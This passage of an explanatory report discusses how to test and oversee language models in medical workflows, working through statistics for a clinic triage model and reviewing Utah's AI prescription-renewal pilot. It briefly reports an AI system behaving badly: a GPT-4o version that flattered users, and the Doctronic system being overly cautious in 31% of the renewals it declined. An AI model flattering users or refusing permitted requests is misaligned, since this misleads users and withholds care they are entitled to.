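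Reruns can also reveal an unannounced update by the supplier. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that manufacturers repeat a performance test every night for this purpose. If the clinic reruns 200 letters and random variation normally changes about 4 answers, a night with 15 changes would be very strong evidence of an update or a fault. The clinic can make this comparison using only its usual answers, without knowing whether they are right. But the reruns would probably miss a fault like Anthropic's in its early stage, because a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect only one or two of the 200 letters.

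The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Someone would have to validate these agents too, and their supplier may update them in the same month as the model they supervise. If an agent and the model share a supplier, one fault could affect both.

Someone has to receive the results of monitoring. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to update its adverse event reporting to capture problems such as unstable algorithms, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The telehealth lobby group ATA Action, like the provider groups that commented on the FDA's paper, wants manufacturers to be accountable, according to Pennic's *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). Manufacturers can rerun benchmarks more easily than hospitals can, but a hospital is more likely to learn that a patient had a heart attack after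 the system classified their letter as routine. Banks have an advantage because a lender that follows SR 26-2 and compares a purchased model's outputs with outcomes already holds the repayment records.

### A confidential file on the underlying model

A device maker can't plan for updates that its supplier doesn't disclose. The FDA is therefore considering voluntary master files, in which the developer of a general-purpose model would give the agency confidential information about it. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing its contents. In Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this with a gel capsule maker that tells the FDA what is in its capsules but doesn't tell the drug companies that buy them.

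A file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups of patients and its safety guardrails. It could also include commitments to give notice of updates, which would be the most useful part for change control. US rules already require the holder of a drug master file to notify the companies that rely on it before making a change, so they can amend their own applications. A similar duty for models would give device makers time to run a margin test.

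The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective. The idea's weakness is that developers don't have to take part. The FDA acknowledges in its paper their "limited incentive to disclose", as Innolitics notes. A developer that earns little from medical devices may not want to promise stable versions to a few customers. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up relying heavily on companies to provide updates.

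### Should stronger monitoring excuse weaker evidence before release?

The most contested question in the FDA's paper is whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics calls this the paper's most important idea and has argued for it since 2024. Monitoring measures the current version on the people who use it, whereas a study before sale measures one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and may cost more than a small company can raise. Innolitics has a commercial interest, but its argument is sound, though incomplete. If a supplier replaces its model every few months, a two-year study will describe a product that is no longer sold. Delay also harms patients who would have benefited, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out.

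The main argument against the trade is that monitoring finds failures only after they have happened to patients, and may find them slowly. Suppose a health chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month, 100 of which involve emergencies, and misses 10% of those emergencies. If clinicians review 200 random conversations a month, they will see about two emergencies a month and a missed one about every five months. By then the chatbot will have missed about 50. Testing it on 500 invented emergencies before release would have revealed about 50 misses in a day, without endangering anyone.

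Regulators have also struggled to collect evidence that companies promised to supply later. The FDA approves some drugs early, on preliminary evidence, if the company agrees to confirm the benefit in further trials. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those had missed their original deadlines. A company has less reason to finish its trials quickly once its product is on sale. Hospitals may be slow to give up a tool they have built into their work, as some were with the first Epic sepsis model.

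The FDA might not make the trade even if it adopted the idea. Lenz says FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data. Its quality rules also require manufacturers to verify a device again after a design change, but a generative model's performance may drift without one. Lenz therefore thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to put the monitoring ideas into practice. According to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, the industry group AdvaMed has argued that the agency's existing powers are sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wants updated procedures.

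The case for the trade is strongest for failures that only real use can reveal. In the British study of medical advice, simulated patients didn't predict how real people would use chatbots, and no test before sale can include next year's model. The case is weak for failures that a company could stage cheaply beforehand, such as missed emergencies or wrong doses. The FDA could insist on full testing for those and accept more doubt about the rest, provided the product starts with a small number of patients and errors come to light before they do lasting harm. The authorisation should also state which monitoring results or missed reporting deadlines would require the company to stop.

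## How much testing would one high-stakes workflow need?

The numbers in this hypothetical example are invented unless they come from a named study. A group of family clinics receives 5,000 written messages a month from patients. Nurses read each one and decide whether it is urgent or routine. A nurse phones the patient the same day about an urgent message, while an administrator answers a routine one within three working days. About 100 of the messages (2%) are urgent. The clinics want a language model to do the sorting, so that nurses would read only the messages it flags.

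### The claim to test

A model that labeled every message routine would be 98% accurate, so the clinics can't rely on accuracy alone. They write down a narrower claim: for messages adult patients type in English, this version of the model, with this prompt, misses at most 1% of urgent messages and flags at most 10% of routine ones.

A miss is an urgent message that the model labels routine. A patient with a blood clot might then wait three days for a reply from someone with no medical training. At a miss rate of 1%, the model would miss an urgent message from about one patient a month. The clinics' doctors and patient representatives have to decide whether that is acceptable, because no formula can settle it. The claim also needs the limit on false flags, because a model that flags every message as urgent would never miss one.

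Meeting both kinds of limit at once has been hard for real systems. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested 13 systems on 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians read each message without seeing the systems' answers, and 165 messages contained a hazard according to the final labels. Borrowing from the IDx-DR trial, the team required a sensitivity and a specificity of at least 80% each before a system could sort messages without a clinician. No system met both requirements, nor did any of several hundred combinations of them. The system with the fewest misses, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, caught 160 of the 165 hazards but flagged 91% of all messages.

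The same study shows why testing on invented messages alone is not enough. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 81.5% of the hazards in physician-written scenarios, but only 29.7% of those in real messages. When the team gave it similar labelled examples, its catch rate rose to 100% on the scenarios but fell to 21.8% on the real messages. Anyone who had tested only on the scenarios would have adopted a change that made the system miss more real hazards. Newer models may do better, but the clinics should still test on their own patients' messages.

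### How many urgent messages?

Suppose the model misses a share p of urgent messages, and the clinics test it on n urgent messages that are independent of each other. The chance that it misses none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that fits a perfect result reasonably well, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

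p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of the rule when some were reporting series of operations with no complications. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate above about 10%, but can't rule out a rate of 5%.

For a limit of 1%, the exact formula gives 299 urgent messages. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number for safety tests of AI models. A model that really missed 1% of urgent messages would catch all 299 slightly less than 5% of the time. The limit is one-sided because the clinics don't mind if the model is better than they require. Because only 2% of messages are urgent, the clinics would need about 15,000 messages to find 299 urgent ones.

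A single miss raises the requirement to 473 urgent messages. The table also shows how often a good model, one that misses only 0.5% of urgent messages, would pass each version of the test.

| Misses allowed | Urgent messages needed | Total messages to read | Chance that a model with a 0.5% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | About 15,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | About 24,000 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | About 31,000 | 39% |
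| 12 | About 1,940 | About 97,000 | 82% |

The smallest test protects patients as well as the largest, but it would reject a model twice as good as required almost four times out of five. The clinics choose the test in the second row because they have kept five months of messages, and they know that a good model may still fail it.

The clinics have to make this choice before the test. Suppose they planned to use 299 urgent messages, saw one miss, and then added 174 more to reach 473. This second chance would raise the overall probability that a model with a true miss rate of 1% passes from 5% to 7.6%. Trying several prompts on the test messages would raise the probability of a pass much more. If 20 prompts each had a true miss rate of 1% and their errors were unrelated, there would be a 64% chance that at least one handled all 299 messages without a miss. The clinics should therefore choose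 the prompt using a separate set of messages, as Basu and colleagues did when they set their systems' thresholds.

The best guess of the miss rate is lower than the upper limit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and to combine the result with what people already know. That is good advice for predicting how many patients the model will fail, but it is less suitable for setting a pass mark, because a clinic that is keen on the model could start from a favourable assumption and need very little evidence to pass it.

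### Can the clinics read fewer messages?

Doctors have to decide which of the 24,000 old messages were urgent. If two doctors read each one independently at 30 seconds a message, this takes 400 hours, plus time for a third to settle disagreements.

Reading only some of the messages would save the doctors time and would be enough to support a miss rate limit of 10%, but not 1%. They could read the 4,000 or so messages that a nurse or the model had flagged, or that came before an emergency visit, and a random 2,000 of the other 20,000. Suppose they find 480 urgent messages in the first group and none in the random sample. By the rule of three, up to 0.15% of the 20,000 could still be urgent, which is 30 messages. The model would have missed all 30, so its miss rate could be nearly 6% even if it had caught all 480.

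Errors by the doctors also matter more at this level. If they wrongly label five of about 23,500 routine messages as urgent, a perfect model will appear to have missed five urgent messages. The doctors should recheck the apparent misses along with a random sample of the urgent messages the model caught, without knowing which are which. If they recheck only the apparent misses, every correction will favour the model.

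### Five runs of 300 messages

Running 300 urgent messages five times each usually doesn't give the clinics 1,500 independent results, because many of a model's errors recur when it is given the same message again.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between messages and not from differences between runs of the same message. If there are m runs per message, the design effect is

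1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

and dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent cases they are worth. With five runs and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the 1,500 results are worth about 357 cases. Even an unlimited number of runs would be worth only 300 ÷ 0.8 = 375.

A correlation of 0.8 is realistic. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated the same items ten times, and the correlation between repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 on one benchmark. At those correlations, ten ratings of an item were worth between one and two independent ratings.

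If the model missed nothing in 1,500 runs, treating the runs as independent would give an upper limit of 0.2% on the miss rate. Counting them as 357 independent cases would give about 0.8%. But the clinics can't calculate the correlation from a test with no misses, because the results don't vary, so the cautious choice is to count 300 cases and report 1%. The same problem arises when one patient sends six messages about the same rash.

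Repeated runs measure how stable the answers are. Suppose 10 of the 300 messages each have a 20% chance of being missed. A single run would catch all ten about 11% of the time, making the model look perfect. Five runs would almost certainly reveal at least one miss, and the clinics could then check whether the missed messages had anything in common. Pham, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, had ChatGPT-4 sort 150 invented messages twice. The second run provides evidence about consistency, but the study still covers only 150 messages.

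### How many urgent messages do the nurses miss?

A limit of 1% could be far stricter than current practice or slightly looser, and the clinics won't know which until they measure their nurses' error rate. Published figures are only a rough guide. Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, report that primary care triage underestimated urgency in 10% to 19% of patients. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, nurses underestimated urgency in 3.7% of calls, counting only errors that mattered clinically. An English study, *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, compared triage decisions with the care that nearly 99,000 patients later received and found possible under-triage in 1.7%.

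These studies define an error differently, and they all divide by the total number of patients or calls, not by the number of urgent ones. In the invented clinics, only 2% of messages are urgent, so nurses who missed 85 of every 100 urgent messages would also have an under-triage rate of 1.7%. A systematic review that Nguyen and colleagues cite gives a more useful figure. It found that telephone triage was safe for 97% of all patients but only 89% of high-urgency patients.

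The clinics already have the evidence they need about their own nurses. The old messages come with the decisions the nurses made on ordinary working days, without knowing anyone would check. The doctors can judge the same messages without seeing those decisions.

### Choosing a margin

To find out whether the model is worse than the nurses by more than an agreed margin, the clinics can use the same kind of test as for a new model version. Medical researchers call it a non-inferiority test, and the Swedish breast-screening trial used one. If d is the model's miss rate minus the nurses' miss rate and M is the margin, the two hypotheses are

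- d ≥ M: the model is unacceptably worse
- d < M: the model is not unacceptably worse.

The clinics start by assuming the first. They accept the second only if the whole 95% confidence interval for d is below M.

For drug trials, FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) limits the margin M to the whole benefit of the existing drug over a placebo. Companies normally have to use a smaller margin, so that the new drug preserves a worthwhile part of that benefit. For the clinics, the equivalent of a placebo is answering messages in the order they arrive. If M were the nurses' whole benefit over that, a model barely better than not sorting at all could pass.

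The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) asks for a clinical reason why patients could accept a loss of that size. It rejects choosing a wide margin because the sample is too small for a narrower one, or because the new method is expected to be more convenient. It also strongly discourages changing the margin after the results are in. The clinics settle on a margin of 1 percentage point, which is one extra missed message a month.

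A margin this small is expensive if the model is only as good as the nurses. Suppose each misses 5% of urgent messages, and they give different answers on 6%. To have an 80% chance of passing, the clinics would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.06 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 4,700 urgent messages,

or nearly four years' worth. If the model misses only 1% while the nurses miss 5%, about 150 would be enough, because the true difference is much further from the margin.

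A careless study makes non-inferiority easier to show. If most of the urgent messages are as obvious as "I have crushing chest pain", the nurses and the model will both catch nearly all of them, and the test won't show which is better at the difficult ones. Random mistakes in the doctors' labels also make the two look more alike. Under the European guideline, companies should therefore show that their trial could have detected a difference if there was one. The clinics can similarly check that their test distinguishes the model from an obviously poor method, such as a search for the word "urgent".

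### What the overall miss rate can hide

Suppose 30 of the 480 urgent messages come from patients over 80, and the model catches all 30. The upper limit on its miss rate for that group is still about 10%. To establish a 1% limit for each of five age groups, the clinics would need 299 urgent messages from each group with no misses, or almost 1,500 in total. Basu and colleagues attached a warning to any subgroup with fewer than 30 hazards. The clinics could collect extra messages from the groups they are most worried about, accept a 5% limit for each group (which takes 59 urgent messages per group with no misses), or keep sending some groups' messages straight to a nurse.

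They should also write some deliberately hard cases, which they could base on the instructions to models in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026). For example, an anxious patient may write in alarm about something minor, and a severe long-term illness may be less urgent than a milder new one. A doctor may already have seen the patient about the problem, or the patient's age or medical history may make an ordinary symptom dangerous. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), Cai, Bi and colleagues combined clear emergencies with borderline cases and cases containing misleading clues.

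A hard case provides the most evidence when good models usually pass it and bad ones usually fail. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a test makes 90% of unsafe models misbehave but only 10% of safe ones. Behaving well once in that test is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts, if an unsafe model misbehaves on one in 1,000 of those prompts and a safe model on one in 2,000. A test that nearly every model fails provides very little evidence. The clinics should report the hard cases separately, because adding 100 of them to the 480 ordinary urgent messages would produce a miss rate that describes neither group.

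Some failures are too rare to show up reliably in any test the clinics could run. If the model always misses one kind of urgent message, and that kind makes up one in 10,000 urgent messages, the clinics would need about 30,000 urgent messages to have a 95% chance of including one. At 100 a month, collecting them would take 25 years. Testing on more old messages also wouldn't show how the model handles a drug that goes on sale next year, or a new feature that lets patients attach photographs. The clinics can reduce this risk by limiting what reaches the model. Ordinary software can send a nurse any message that has an attachment, is in another language or is unusually long. Every automatic reply can also tell patients to phone if they get worse.

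### Four stages

The clinics release the system in stages and write down in advance what would stop each stage. They have to set these rules themselves. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, points out that existing frameworks don't specify which warning signs should trigger a new evaluation.

| Stage | What happens | Result that stops it |
|---|---|---|
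| Retrospective test | The model sorts 24,000 old messages | The model fails the comparison with the nurses, or flags more than 10% of routine messages. More than one miss rules out sampled review |
| Shadow deployment | For two months, the model sorts live messages but nobody acts on its answers | Five or more misses among about 200 urgent messages, or any message that the software loses |
| Use with full review | Nurses read every message the same day, starting with the flagged ones | Nurses correct fewer than 80% of the wrong labels that testers plant, or an urgent message waits until the next day |
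| Use with sampled review | Nurses read the flagged messages and a random 10% of the rest | Two urgent messages in three months of samples, or one serious injury after a miss |

In the retrospective test, the model misses 4 of the 480 urgent messages (0.8%) and flags 8% of the routine ones. The nurses had missed 24 urgent messages (5%), including three of the four that the model missed. The model's miss rate is 4.2 points lower than the nurses' (95% interval 2.3 to 6.0), so it easily passes the comparison. But the upper limit on its miss rate is 1.9%, so it fails the 1% test. Under the plan, it can go on to shadow deployment and full review but not to sampled review.

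Some of the clinics' managers will want to relax the limit. Their argument is reasonable, since a model that misses 0.8% of urgent messages would probably serve patients better than nurses who miss 5%. But full review gives patients most of that benefit, as long as the nurses keep reading properly, so keeping the limit mainly takes more of the clinics' time. If the clinics now think 1% was too strict, they can set a new limit and test it on new messages. The argument for acting sooner would be much stronger if the clinics had too few nurses and messages were already waiting for days.

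The shadow stage is too short to test the 1% claim again, but it can catch a large drop in performance. A model that missed 1% would have five or more misses in 200 only about 5% of the time, while one that missed 5% would do so about 97% of the time. The stage also shows how the system handles live data. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using it to record delays, missing data and how often the model is run on patients it wasn't designed for. Hospitals vary widely in how they run such trials, and there are no clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

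Sampling alone will be a poor safeguard for any later version that reaches sampled review. If the model got much worse and missed ten urgent messages a month, the stopping rule would have about an 80% chance of catching this within three months, but by then about 30 patients would have waited. The clinics should therefore also check every patient who goes to an emergency department within a week of sending a message that the model classified as routine.

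### Putting the argument in writing

The clinics now have test results, staff procedures and a list of worries, and someone has to show how they fit together. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal to modernise the method, adds a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument.

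*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a case where the model labelled a plain description of a stroke as routine. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the claim might not follow even from good evidence.

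After the shadow stage, the clinics' main claim is that the model can safely decide the order in which nurses read messages, as long as a nurse reads every message the same day. Part of the case might look like this.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses no more urgent messages than the nurses, within 1 point | 480 urgent messages from the retrospective test | Undermining: the doctors saw the nurses' decisions before labelling | Refuted, because the software hid them |
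| The result applies to next year's messages | Two months of shadow deployment in spring | Undercutting: winter brings more chest infections | Accepted as a remaining doubt, with a repeat test in December |
| Nurses still notice urgent messages that the model didn't flag | None yet | Rebutting: nurses skim unflagged messages when they are short of staff | Open |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes rules under which a claim, and every claim that depends on it, is unsupported until someone has either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. The defeater in the third row is still open, so the clinics cannot yet make their main claim. They can make the smaller claim that it is safe to try full review for three months while a second nurse rereads a random sample of unflagged messages, and use the trial to settle the question.

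An assurance case can still mislead its readers, because people who want approval may make the argument look well tested by listing defeaters they can easily refute. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that they record why they raised or dismissed each defeater, what they assumed, and how much harm it could do. A reviewer can then see whether the serious doubts got as much attention as the easy ones.

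British hospitals already have to do something similar. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS team first ran its AI system in shadow mode. The team used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare the safety case that the NHS standard DCB0160 requires.

### What if this costs too much?

The doctors' 400 hours of labelling are the largest expense. Sampled review would eventually save the nurses about 4,000 message readings, or 34 hours, a month. At that rate, it would take about a year to save as many hours as the doctors spent, and longer to recover the cost if doctors' time costs more than nurses'. The clinics can reuse the labelled messages to test later versions of the model. But a single clinic with 500 messages a month would need nearly four years to collect 473 urgent ones. It can't justify letting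 the model sort messages alone without testing whether the model misses urgent ones, so it could pool its messages with other clinics, keep a nurse reading everything, or decide not to use the model for this.

Most uses need far less testing than this. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of evaluation and governance, recommends matching the intensity of testing to the clinical risk. Suppose a nurse has already set aside the urgent messages, and the clinics want the model to sort the rest into billing, prescriptions and appointments. If it makes a mistake, an administrator spends a minute forwarding the message. The clinics might tolerate an error rate of 10%.

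The clinics could test this on 200 recent messages and allow up to 12 errors, which keeps the upper limit on the error rate below 10%. Every message counts towards the 200, not just the urgent 2%, so one administrator can label them all in about two hours. The clinics can skip the shadow stage, count how often staff correct the model, and stop using it if corrections exceed 10% in any month. They should still write down the claim and pass mark first, and test on messages nobody used to write the prompt, but the whole assurance case would fit on half a page.

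The half page should also rule out other uses. Suppose administrators start answering prescription messages first because those patients may be running out of medicine. If the model misfiles one of those messages under billing, someone could be left without insulin, so a test that allowed 10% errors would no longer be enough.

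## Who should judge whether the evidence is enough?

The family clinics in the last example wrote their own claim, labelled their own messages and ran their own test. When the model failed to meet the 1% limit, only their own plan stopped the managers from relaxing the limit. A clinic with less money or fewer nurses might well have relaxed it.

A good judge understands the task and the test methods, can see everything behind the results, gains nothing from approval and has the power to refuse. Nobody meets all of these conditions. A developer can't validate a workflow it doesn't see, so it doesn't know, for example, that a clinic's scanner drops the second page. Organisations that rent a model, such as the clinic, can't inspect it and don't know what was in its training data.

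### What each judge knows and can refuse

| Judge | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model | Weights, training data and internal tests, but not the customer's workflow | Low, because it sells the model | Can withhold the model or forbid a use |
| Vendor of the finished product | The product and its typical customers | Its own prompts and tests, but often not the model inside | Low, for the same reason | Can decide not to sell |
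| The deploying organisation's validators | The workflow, the staff and the cases | Everything local, but little about the model | Middling, because their employer wants the savings | As much as management allows |
| Regulator before release | The rules and similar products | Whatever applicants must submit | High | Can block the sale |
| Court | Little, without experts | Can order disclosure | High | Can exclude evidence or award damages |
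| Licensing board | The profession's work | Complaints and the records of licence holders | High towards companies, low towards the profession | Can take away a person's licence |
| Accredited outside evaluator | Test methods | Whatever a contract or law provides | Depends on who pays | None, unless a rule requires its approval |

The best argument for letting the developer judge is that only it can search the training data for test questions or fix a fault for every customer at once. But its tests can miss problems, as OpenAI's did before it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. A vendor sees its product at hundreds of sites, so it can notice a fault that one hospital might take years to find. Epic had that advantage, but it reported much better performance for its first sepsis model than outside researchers found.

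Only the deploying organisation's validators can watch the whole workflow, including the nurse, but they often lack the standing to challenge a model effectively. For example, JPMorgan's validators approved a value-at-risk model even though they knew its spreadsheets were error-prone.

A regulator can refuse approval before anyone gets hurt, and can demand confidential results that a customer would never see. But its review may not cover the AI model. The FDA cleared UpDoc as a dose calculator and published no assessment of its language model. A court can force a company to hand over documents, and the other side has every reason to look for flaws in them. But a court has to wait for a dispute, which usually means waiting for harm. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled who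 is liable for AI prescribing errors, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

Members of a licensing board know what competent practice looks like, and they can end a career. But they can also use their authority to protect their profession from competition. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening, a service that dentists also sold. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board had no automatic exemption from competition law. A medical board would have a similar conflict of interest if it judged software that competes with doctors.

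### Practitioners or outside scientists?

Forensic scientists have argued for decades about whose opinion of a method should count. The answer matters most in states that still use the general-acceptance test, under which courts admit evidence from a method only if the relevant scientific community accepts it. If that community consists only of the examiners who use the method, almost any method will pass, because people seldom spend a career on something they think is worthless. Some methods will fail if the community also includes statisticians and psychologists who study error.

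Prosecutors sided with practitioners in their reply to PCAST, with some reason, because an outsider may misread an "inconclusive" answer that followed a laboratory's rules. But examiners have a professional stake in their method. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court said that general acceptance means little if the field is unreliable, and gave astrology as an example.

New York's highest court applied similar reasoning to New York City's DNA program in *People v. Williams* (2020). The city's laboratory had developed the program and was its only user. The court ruled that the trial judge should have held a hearing before admitting the results, and it wanted support from scientists with no professional interest in the program.

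Each group is good at judging a different part of the evidence. Examiners know which prints turn up in real cases and which mistakes do the most damage. Measurement specialists know whether a study supports the claimed error rate. A panel that lacks either group will probably miss something. In medical AI, as Utah found in 2026, the engineers are the practitioners of the method and the doctors are the outsiders, although the doctors know the task best.

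### Utah and the AI system that renews prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, which offers free health information through a chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's Department of Commerce, can temporarily suspend state rules so that a company can test a product. In October 2025 the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic and the state's licensing division, and it published the agreement as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

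A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against pharmacy records and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The original list had 192 drugs, including antidepressants and blood thinners but no controlled substances.

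Doctronic's main evidence was a study, co-written by its founders, of 500 urgent-care visits. The system's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of visits, and its leading diagnosis agreed in 81%. Those results are good, but they come from a different context of use than prescription renewal. Urgent-care patients describe a new complaint, whereas the decision to renew a blood-pressure drug may depend on how someone's kidneys have changed over a year. The study also found no hallucinations (invented statements), but finding none in 500 cases only rules out a rate above about 0.6%. Much of the evidence about renewals would have to come from the pilot.

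The Office and the licensing division accepted this. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch, and Doctronic adopted many of their suggestions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system had gone live. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that five AI specialists oversaw the programme, none of them a doctor. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Zach Boyd, who directs the Office, defended its role, calling the Department of Commerce "the entity that draws and redraws those lines all the time", meaning the lines between professions.

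The agreement divided physician review into three phases. Doctors would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would check every renewal after it reached the pharmacy. They would then check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Doctronic had to report to the Office each month, and the Office could end the agreement at any time.

Starting with full review was sensible, but the rule for moving on was weak. The parties committed to measuring how often doctors agreed with the system but set no figure that would count as failure. With 192 drugs on the list, 250 patients is barely more than one per drug. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among those patients, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later made the rule stricter. Each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions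 of its own before it can advance, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported on the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. The 97% is poor evidence because getting second opinions only on doubtful cases can raise the approval rate but never lower it.

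The 91% figure should also be read with caution. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they saw the system's recommendation before judging it, which may have influenced them. In State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, officials reported that doctors agreed with the system as often as with each other. Agreement between doctors is a good benchmark if the doctors decide without seeing the system's answer. The officials also said that an independent check of the company's data had begun.

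The reviewers thought the system was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it did not renew. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune it to approve more. The tuned system would then need a new test, since the change could also let through more bad renewals.

### What the critics changed

On 20 April, 11 of the medical board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, arguing that every refill requires a new check of side effects, doses and drug interactions. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory, so the judges who knew most about prescribing could not stop the programme.

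Their objections still had an effect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the drug list and requiring doctor's visits and up-to-date blood tests for patients on certain blood thinners. In the same memo, the Office defended the list on the grounds that it already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That defense contradicts the proposed blood-test requirement, and a board of doctors would probably have noticed the problem before launch.

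The Office also found that Doctronic, in its terms of service, claimed it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals. Mello had already raised the question of liability in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget.

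Critics also wanted the system to see each patient's full medical record. The Office encouraged this but did not require it. It argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions with little information, and cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The comparison is fair for a patient who would otherwise run out of medicine, but less fair for one whose own doctor would have checked the record.

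The FDA could also have judged the evidence. Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that the system meets the agency's definition of a medical device. But the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Law professor Sara Gerke points out in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones.

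About three months after launch, the Office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The agreement ran until October 2026, and the Office says any continuation needs a new decision.

In October, Utah announced three more pilots in the programme, including an app from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne creams. The Office now describes a numerical pass mark for such pilots. Doctors can stop approving each prescription in advance only after they have agreed with the system at least 95% of the time and it has missed none of the cases that its rules should block. This is an improvement, but small samples remain a problem. Nolla's first stage covers 100 patients, and if doctors agreed with the system on 96 of them, the true rate could still be about 90%.

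### Should AI have a medical licence?

Some of Utah's critics would prefer to license clinical AI much as states license doctors. Bressman, Shachar and Stern proposed this in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025) because a language model that interprets tests, doses drugs and counsels patients resembles a clinician more than a device. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, explains that device rules also assume a single manufacturer. With generative AI, one company may build the model, another adapt it and a third add tools, and nobody is clearly responsible for the result.

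In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel apply the idea of licensing to AI systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. They expect the shortage of doctors to create urgent demand for such systems. Patel and Blumenthal also proposed licensing in 2026.

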